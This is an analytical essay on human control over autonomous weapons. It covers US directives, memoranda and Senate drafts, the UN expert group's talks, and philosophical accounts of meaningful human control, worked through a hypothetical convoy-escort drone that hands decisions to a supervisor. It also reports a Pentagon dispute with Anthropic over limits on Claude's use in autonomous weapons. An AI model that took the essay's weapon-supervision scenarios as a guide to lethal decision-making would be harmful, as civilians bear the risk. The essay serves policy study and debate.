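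A week before Hegseth signed the memorandum, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events suggested the agencies were putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. The memorandum makes refusing harder than approving, because an official who refuses has to write an explanation and the announcement mentions no such requirement for one who approves.

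Events on the Texas border earlier in the year are evidence for both sides. In February, border officials fired an anti-drone laser, on loan from the Pentagon, at what turned out to be a metallic balloon. Later that month, soldiers used a laser to shoot down one of the border agency's own drones. Demirjian reports in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed nearby airspace each time because nobody had obtained its approval for the lasers. The FAA and the Pentagon held demonstrations in March, and in April the FAA (2026) announced that a joint safety assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft.

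Supporters of faster approval can say that the dispute delayed a useful weapon by two months and ended in approval anyway. Opponents can reply that a two-month assessment could have been done before the first shot. In November, five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment, according to Singsit (2026), in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. But the FAA was assessing the danger to aircraft, while both February mistakes were misidentified targets. To catch those, testers would have needed trials with balloons and unannounced friendly drones.

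Ten days could be enough for the legal review of a system with a handover if the trials are complete and the lawyers can insist on seeing the results before the review period begins. The ban on repeat safety reviews is more worrying. It is reasonable if "configuration" and "use case" include the number of drones per supervisor, the supervisor's training, the quality of the link and how many civilians live nearby. If they mean only the hardware and its purpose, a system that passed its trials on a remote range with one drone per supervisor could be used at a base beside a city with six drones per supervisor, and nobody would have to test the handover again.

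## What current rules require of human control

Hegseth's memorandum affects how quickly officials approve a counter-drone weapon. An older Pentagon directive, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, sets most of what they must check about human control. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, but states haven't agreed on a treaty specifically for autonomous weapons.

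The supervisor on the convoy road needs the drone to detect that its objectives conflict, hand her the decision and leave her enough time to make it. Some of the rules and drafts below come close to requiring a handover, but none is known to require a test for conflicting objectives or to set a minimum time for a person to reply.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a 2012 version. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

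The directive's central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats told the United Nations that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone over a village need different kinds of supervision, but a standard that adapts to the time available can't guarantee people more time to decide. If an engagement lasts four seconds, a developer can argue that the judgment people exercised before switching the weapon on was appropriate.

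The rule mentioned earlier, that a weapon must stop or ask an operator if it can't keep to the commander's limits on time and area or "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", is the closest thing to a handover duty. Suppose the commander's orders forbid the escort drone from firing when a civilian vehicle is within the blast area. When the bus pulls up beside the truck, the drone can no longer attack within its constraints, so it has to stop or ask.

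This applies only to constraints that someone set beforehand. It also treats stopping as always sufficient, so a drone that holds fire while a truck bomb reaches the convoy has complied, and never has to check whether holding fire defeats another objective.

The directive is more specific about displays, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. They must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. That should reduce confusion about whether the operator or the system is handling the truck. The directive wouldn't require designers to show how many people each option may kill or how many seconds are left.

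The most useful provision on timing is the definition of a supervised weapon, which must let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This implies that operators must have enough time to react, but the definition doesn't say how to measure that time.

### Who reviews the weapon

Three officials carry out each of the two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. Before fielding, they and the under secretary for acquisition verify that the weapon's displays, training and doctrine have been demonstrated to allow appropriate human judgment. The current directive therefore allows them to demand timing results like those described in the previous section, but does not require them to.

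The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list doesn't include the number of drones per supervisor, so an increase from three to six might not trigger a review. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes in use that could contribute to failures, which should detect such an increase.

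Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review at all:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only vehicles its operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends people against a fast attack |
| Supervised weapon that protects a deployed uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel and attacks only equipment |
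| Jammer that selects enemy radios by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Supervised drone that hunts missile launchers in enemy territory | Yes | It isn't defending anything nearby |

The escort drone is harder to classify because the text supports two readings. The drone has a supervisor, it protects occupied vehicles, and a truck bomb is a fast attack, so the developer could argue that it is exempt if a truck with a driver counts as equipment. An official could reply that the exemption covers "local defense", and that choosing between vehicles on a public road is very different from shooting down missiles.

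The exemption removes only the senior review, so testing, training and legal review still apply. Even so, the exemption covers the attacks that leave a supervisor the least time. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons.

The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is uncertain too. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. If they may, software determines which tanks belonged to the formation, even though the swarm may never have gone through the senior review and no one is required to monitor it.

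### An order to update the directive

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to finish the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires that the AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This resembles human-on-the-loop control, but the correction doesn't have to come before the weapon fires, so a crew that shut down its battery after hitting a friendly jet could claim to have met the definition. The memorandum also doesn't require a person to approve or supervise each attack.

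The Pentagon appears not to have released a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without announcing it.

People who follow the directive disagree about how much a revision matters. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said he feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and that taking people out of the decision would make killing, and therefore war, easier. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study described earlier, was less worried. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and he said the update was written to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

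Just Security proposes keeping the directive's basic structure but clarifying how narrow a "specific target group" has to be. It also proposes that the update cover AI outside the weapon that plans and carries out several steps. That would help with handover, because planning software could choose whether to protect the convoy or the bus before the drone's supervisor saw either.

The Pentagon is reorganising without waiting for the new text. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned command for drones and robots should begin operating by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes emphasises building affordable unmanned systems quickly and doesn't mention supervision, though one sentence is weak evidence of how the command would use them.

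### The April targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing what to attack, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but unpublished. A new chapter describes a move from today's systems, in which people initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to human-on-the-loop control. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would operate without human monitoring.

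These passages are predictions and don't authorise any particular weapon. Each weapon would still need approval under the directive. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't provide them. Such guidelines could specify what a system should do when its objectives conflict.

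A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. According to a broader statement to NOTUS, the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which expressly provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The two statements could both be true if "in the loop" refers to the wider process of planning and launching the weapon, but then they don't assure the supervisor that she will get to decide about the bus.

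The question of who decides also came up in a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to NDTV, Anthropic supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks but insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Just Security describes the use of Claude in such weapons as one of several subjects of the dispute. The June memorandum doesn't name any company, but it orders agencies to make sure no supplier can disable or block AI that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government says the aim is to protect those troops.

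### The Senate's draft

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's provisions on AI and autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

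The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements for the weapon. People must be able to supervise it, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of its target selection, including the logic behind it. This is potentially stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. If the requirements cover every autonomous weapon, a drone built without an antenna could hardly meet them. Ukrainian specialists examined drones of this kind after the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

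The list still describes equipment more than performance. A drone with a working stop button would have a method of intervention even if its supervisor was busy with five other drones and saw the alert too late. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment looks like. Neither account of the draft mentions a duty to detect conflicts between objectives.

The draft's most valuable provision for studying handovers may be a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At least people inside the government could begin to learn from it how often supervisors stop mistaken attacks.

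The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft is stricter about nuclear weapons and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described a related Senate provision as still awaiting the bill's final text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Reed is in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets in January, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If the provisions don't survive this year, he will be well placed to try again.

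### What the UN expert group agreed

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what a future instrument on autonomous weapons could contain. According to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), 128 states were part of the agreement. The agreed "elements" leave open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

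A week later, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the elements in a speech recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that the law of war applies to it. They require control and human judgment so that the weapon's use complies with that law, and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, the latter based on people being able to understand its use and likely effects.

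A draft from the previous December in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Human-on-the-loop weapons would probably fall within this description, because a supervised drone can do that whenever its supervisor does not intervene.

In den Bosch didn't mention conflicting objectives, a handover or a minimum time in his summary. But an August draft contained a relevant rule, according to an ICRC working paper (2026). The rule would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack people couldn't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC also valued four measures in the draft as practical guidance on how people exercise judgement and control.

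The rule about effects would apply mainly before launch. A commander who couldn't predict whether buses would be on the road might have to keep the drone away, or restrict it to a stretch of road that soldiers had closed. Either step would protect bus passengers better than a hurried handover. The rule wouldn't help a supervisor facing a conflict between objectives that the planners hadn't foreseen.

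The August draft isn't a reliable guide to what states finally accepted. Austria's delegate complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

States also disagree about what the agreed words mean. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in a session on the final report that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law. It added that they don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the text this way could accept it without changing how it supervises its drones.

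### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements, and finished early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

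Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". It also reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that most countries favoured binding rules while the United States and Russia opposed them.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts support at 98 states halfway through the conference. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, counted 163 states behind an October resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Neither majority could force a decision in Geneva, where members work by consensus.

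Several governments had set out their positions in September:

| Country | On rules and human control | On what should come next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should choose its form, and the case for new limits is unconvincing | More discussion in the expert group |
| China | Supports continued development of rules | A mandate acceptable to all |
| United Kingdom | The law of war should be the basis for the talks | A mandate that preserves the consensus |
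| Austria | People must always remain in control, and the law needs to be clearer | Negotiation of a protocol |

These are short diplomatic statements, so they contain little detail about what each country requires of its own supervisors. China's and Britain's statements are compatible with almost any level of control. As discussed earlier, Ukraine officially claims not to field weapons that select their own targets, which is more specific.

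Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to limit. The existing duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies to supervised drones but doesn't specify how much a supervisor must be able to see. If the drone doesn't report a bus in the strike area, the supervisor may have no reason to stop the strike.

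Austria's main reply is that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Under Russia's approach, one army could count the decision to launch as human control, another could require a supervisor with time to intervene, and both could claim to comply with the law.

Other supporters want outright bans on some weapons. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Stop Killer Robots, which would also ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control. The UN human rights office says weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain without a ban.

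A ban on targeting people might not cover the escort drone, because its target is a truck, even though firing would kill the driver and probably some bus passengers. Their protection would then depend on a treaty's restrictions on weapons it doesn't ban, which is where states could write rules about handover.

A fixed minimum decision time, such as 30 seconds, would rule out guns that defend ships against missiles, yet it would be too short for a supervisor whose drones had all raised alerts at once. A better rule would require a state that relies on a supervisor to show, in realistic trials, that she can usually understand the situation and respond before the time budget runs out. If she can't, the state would have to restrict where the weapon operates, or stop counting her as a safeguard.

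## The argument over meaningful human control

People disagree about what control is, so trials that measure how often a supervisor answers within the time allowed can't show whether an answer she reaches in eight seconds gives her control of the attack.

Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began publishing papers that called for the law to require this control over each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. They think governments liked the phrase because anyone can understand it and it is vague enough for opponents to share. It also let diplomats discuss what people must do instead of arguing about what "autonomous" means. But even its supporters don't agree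 on what makes control meaningful.

A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is a standard example of control that isn't meaningful. The supervisor on the convoy road is in a better position because she has a veto, a message describing the conflict, about 15 seconds to understand it and eight seconds to decide.

### A veto and eight seconds

Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would say this is not enough. He relies on the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. Stress or a rushed decision easily disrupts deliberate reasoning. People then reason automatically, settling on one reading of an ambiguous scene and ignoring missing evidence. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody checks the surroundings and finds he is shooting at a wolf that hunts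 his goats. The line in the handover message about what the drone can't see partly addresses this problem by reminding the supervisor that evidence is missing.

Sharkey sets five conditions for meaningful control. The person must have full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, and take an active mental part in it. The person must also have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a way to stop the attack quickly. The supervisor clearly meets only the last condition. "Full awareness" is too strict if Sharkey means it literally, because an officer who orders artillery fire over a hill doesn't have it either. It would be more workable to require awareness of the facts that could change the decision, but the supervisor doesn't know what the truck is carrying.

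Sharkey also ranks five ways of dividing the work between people and software. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of his scale and reach more permissive conclusions:

| Arrangement | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal, if she meets the five conditions | Allowed by default |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable, if she has time to deliberate | Allowed by default |
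| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | By agreed exception, such as for a target planned in advance |
| Software attacks unless a person vetoes it | Unacceptable | By agreed exception, only for defence against equipment |
| Software attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless limits on area and time are extremely tight |

Sharkey rejects even having a person approve a computer's recommendations, because people tend to accept them. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles. Operators who only approved recommendations were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

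The handover partly answers Sharkey's objection to a veto. When the drone detects a conflict, it holds fire by default and the supervisor chooses between options the software has set out, which is close to an arrangement he might accept. He would still object to the eight seconds, though he doesn't say how many would be enough. The handover also helps only with conflicts the drone detects. If it doesn't detect the bus, the supervisor again has only a veto and no reason to use it.

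Amoroso and Tamburrini derive their requirements from three roles that they think people must always fill. The "fail-safe actor" catches mistakes that would lead to unlawful attacks. The "accountability attractor" is someone a court could hold criminally responsible. The "moral agency enactor" makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

How much human control a weapon requires depends on what it is for, where it operates and how it works. A human veto is enough for a gun that shoots down missiles over open water. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they call for more control. States would have to agree on each exception to the strict default, which would apply to any weapon they hadn't discussed.

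The escort drone attacks an occupied vehicle on a road full of civilians, so it falls under the default. The supervisor would have to choose the target herself, even if she had eighty seconds instead of eight to use a veto.

Armed forces have sometimes reached similar conclusions on their own. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile always found its own targets within an area that a person had marked out. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

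### Tracking and tracing

Both of those accounts ask what the person nearest the attack can do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask instead whether the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures responds to human reasons. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to. Her behaviour comes from her own mind, but it doesn't respond to her reasons in the way that responsibility requires.

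Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the commander wants no attack if children are present. The drone has to detect children when they are there, avoid false detections when they aren't, and change its behavior accordingly. It must also be able to do this in circumstances it doesn't happen to meet.

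Correct answers in testing aren't enough, because a system can reach them for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but somebody noticed that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, a drone that learned to recognise truck bombs by the dust on them could pass every test on one road and fail on the next.

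The other condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must lead back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They don't have to be present when the system acts, because responsibility can come from an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

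The tracing condition requires one person to understand both what the drone can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know that the drone often misses people behind walls, but they assume the commander will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack, but thinks the drone sees nearly everyone. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one meets the condition, so the drone is outside meaningful human control.

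Under this account, the system could be under control even if the supervisor never touches a button in her eight seconds, provided that the drone reliably responds to the bus and a commander understands its limits and accepts responsibility for using it. If the drone responds to dust and nobody understands that, the system is out of control even if she presses "Fire".

An irreconcilable conflict is a difficult case for tracking, because the relevant reasons support incompatible actions and nobody has ranked them. A drone that adds up weighted scores would be responding to a ranking that no person holds. The best it can do is respond to the conflict itself by returning the decision to a person, so a handover may be part of what tracking requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't draw this conclusion, but it fits their account.

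Under this account, a system can pass both tests and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. This is a sensible result, because who controlled an attack and whether it was right are different questions. But the account is flexible enough to be hard to enforce, since it doesn't specify whose reasons the system must follow. People who disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept may disagree about whether the same drone is tracking the right reasons.

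### Control through command

Deveraux thinks the last seconds before an attack receive far too much attention. He argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include all of this, so that no weapon could count as outside human control.

That makes human control true by definition, so the term can't be used to distinguish a careful mission from a reckless one. Deveraux's practical proposals are better. Besides the limits on targets and areas described earlier, he wants a formal qualification for people who plan attacks with these weapons, perhaps with simulated missions like those the Army uses to train soldiers who direct fire. He thinks a trained staff that has planned a lawful attack has exercised the human judgment needed to launch the weapon.

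On the convoy road, this would give most of the control to the commander who chose the route, set the limits and approved the drone. That control covers nearly everything about the mission except the decision the supervisor now faces.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in their own *Meaningful Human Command*, take up the term Devitt introduced but base it on "mission command". In this approach, which many Western armies follow, commanders explain a mission's purpose and limits, then let their subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines in a similar way. They argue that direct control gives up the speed autonomy offers and fails when an enemy breaks the communications link. They also want accountability to rest on a whole unit's rules and practices instead of one person's ability to intervene.

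In one fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour without approval because the mission is meant to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when the message arrives.

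In this handover, nobody answers and the machine goes ahead. That works well in the story, and it is reasonable because the wounded soldier is the main person the detour helps and endangers. But if the escort drone relaxed a limit on civilian harm because its mission was to protect the convoy, it would endanger the people on the bus for the convoy's benefit. Limits that protect outsiders should therefore stay in place when the link fails, even if breaking them seems to serve the commander's purpose.

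Hepworth and colleagues themselves doubt that mission command transfers completely to machines. They don't think a commander and a machine can trust each other, and they accept that how well a machine can follow a commander's intent depends on the context. An officer given vague orders can also guess what the commander would have wanted done about the bus, and can be punished for guessing badly. A unit can discipline its members for a machine's mistake, but Amoroso and Tamburrini object to replacing individual guilt with collective responsibility. Paying compensation for civilian deaths is not a substitute for convicting a person who caused them.

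### Whether a person must judge each attack

Some critics think control requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to Peter Asaro, among others. They also discuss Roorda's reply that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that if commanders ignore the procedures, it will be clear whom to blame.

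The best evidence for Roorda's view is that armies already work this way without much objection. A pilot may fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks and leave the allocation of missiles to individual tanks to the weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as a human choice of targets.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that someone can control an attack from far away and long before it happens, but they doubt that current procedures guarantee such control. Before sending out an autonomous drone, a general would have to assess how it compares with other weapons, whether it can obey the law where it will be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately. A procedure can require her to know all this without giving her the training or time to find out.

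Planning can also fail in simpler cases, such as a stationary target that planners normally have days to study. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings recounts the case in Technology and Society, where she argues against meaningful human control. The case doesn't do much to support Asaro's argument either, since a pilot released the bombs and had no good way of knowing that the coordinates were wrong.

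The earlier case of the bus that arrived late suggests that how much can change after the last human decision probably matters more than whether someone approves each shot. So on a public road, a person should judge each attack unless the commander has closed the road or the drone can reliably break off an attack when civilians appear.

### Whether a machine may settle a conflict between lives

The moral objection to letting a machine decide who dies doesn't depend on how often it makes mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that even in war people must treat those they kill as persons. He thinks that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in a fundamental sense nobody has decided whether the target should live, and that this is deeply disrespectful.

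Susanne Burri replies that a robot attacking because of its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this argument reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison is also weak because a lion hunts without anyone sending it. If armed forces send a drone to a road where it may have to choose between a bus and a convoy, it is reasonable to ask whether they gave enough thought to the bus passengers.

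However, Sparrow's argument may set a standard that human soldiers don't meet. The people on the bus aren't the target, and a supervisor who reads "about 8 die" and presses a button has hardly acknowledged them as individuals. An artillery crew may never learn that the passengers were there.

A better reason to involve a person is that, without an agreed ranking of the objectives, nobody has authorised the machine to choose between them. A supervisor may not choose more wisely, but she can have the authority to choose and can answer for her choice.

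A complete ban on machines settling such conflicts isn't possible once the drone is on the road, because if the supervisor doesn't answer, the fallback action determines whether the passengers or the convoy bear the danger. The most anyone can require is that a named person chose the fallback and understood whom it would endanger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept accountability for the result. A commander who leaves the matter to a weighted score should do the same, although accepting responsibility doesn't make the score a good way to choose.

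### Whether speed excuses less control

The case for accepting less human control in a fast war is easiest to make with missiles. People take about half a second to notice a problem and react, even when they are paying full attention, and Cummings says this is why some defensive weapons may fire by themselves. Hepworth and colleagues extend the argument to military operations in general, because each side wants to sense, decide and act before the other. An army that waited for its supervisors could lose to one that didn't, and people also die when an army loses.

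Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the argument for missile defences but not for attacks in general. If each side builds faster weapons because the other has them, a supervisor will be watching decisions that she can't follow. They also see an advantage in making attacks wait for a human decision, because autonomous weapons that react to one another at machine speed could start a war that nobody intended. But one army can't secure this advantage by slowing down alone, because the other side's weapons would still react at full speed.

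An enemy decides how fast a missile flies, but the driver of the truck on the convoy road determines only part of the supervisor's forty seconds. Her own side chose to give her six drones, use a road shared with buses and have no second supervisor ready, so it can't reasonably treat the resulting lack of time as forced on it by the war.

Even a genuine need for speed excuses only the lack of control. It doesn't turn a useless veto into a useful one.

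### Whether better average results would be enough

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, co-wrote the study of supervisors' capacity described earlier. Sharkey concludes from experiments like hers that people need more time and a larger role. Cummings draws almost the opposite lesson about human error, arguing that giving people too much information and too little time for life-and-death decisions is "very far from meaningful human control", and that the international community should demand proof of performance instead.

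Cummings wants senior officials to certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. She also wants the weapon certified, through testing, as able to identify and attack the target with better odds than a human. For moving or unexpected targets, the weapon would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever met that standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end the legal protection that US manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

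In 2019 she didn't think any weapon came close for moving targets. Image-recognition software could mislabel a school bus lying on its side, and overturned vehicles are common on battlefields. Recognition has improved since then, but software that recognises civilians may still mark targets near them, as Diller and colleagues' simulated drone showed.

Her argument is powerful if the comparison is fair. Suppose people wrongly attack civilians in 10 of every 1,000 encounters and a machine does so in 6. Insisting on human decisions would mean four more wrongful attacks in every 1,000 encounters, and the victims' families could reasonably ask what human control had achieved.

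Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine can be better on average and still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Researchers have found ways to make image software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Suppose five of the machine's six errors are of this kind, and a supervisor with a veto catches four of those five. Two wrongful attacks remain, fewer than either the person or the machine would make alone. She may also veto some necessary attacks, but the fact that a machine does better than a person doesn't show that it does better without a supervisor than with one.

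Proving the difference would also be hard. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 10 and 6 errors per 1,000 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 7,800 encounters each for the people and the machine. (The number for each is 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.006 × 0.994) / 0.004².) At six minutes per encounter, the human trials alone would take about 780 hours. Cummings acknowledges that engineers don't know how to predict when such software will fail in new conditions.

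Certification also requires right answers to compare results with, and there are none when objectives conflict irreconcilably. Trials could show that a drone is better than the supervisor at telling whether the truck carries a bomb, but they could not show that it is better at deciding who should bear the risk.

### The moral crumple zone

The person blamed for an attack may not be the person who controlled it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on someone who had little control over the automated system that failed. The term compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

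One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

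News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and said less about the manufacturer, which knew ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points to the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

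A drone's developer could create the same problem by certifying that every alert gives the supervisor 32 seconds to respond. If she needs 40 because the display is confusing, the records will show that the drone met its specification and she responded too late.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. She is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Military cases are mixed too. An Army board recommended a reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure over the Vincennes withdrawn.

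Her idea is awkward for Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to serve as an accountability attractor. A state could nominally satisfy that requirement by putting a junior officer in front of a screen. They try to prevent this by requiring displays that people can understand and training that covers the weapon's limits. A war crime conviction also requires intent or knowledge, which an officer who never had time to understand the scene would probably lack, but she could still lose her career.

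### When a handover passes on a real decision

A supervisor receives a decision only if her answer can still change what happens and she knows enough to have a reason for it. On the convoy road, five versions of the alert would leave her in very different positions:

| Alert | Can her answer change the outcome? | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives with 32 seconds left and shows both options | Yes | A decision, though a hurried one |
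| Arrives with 10 seconds left | No, because she needs 26 | Only the responsibility |
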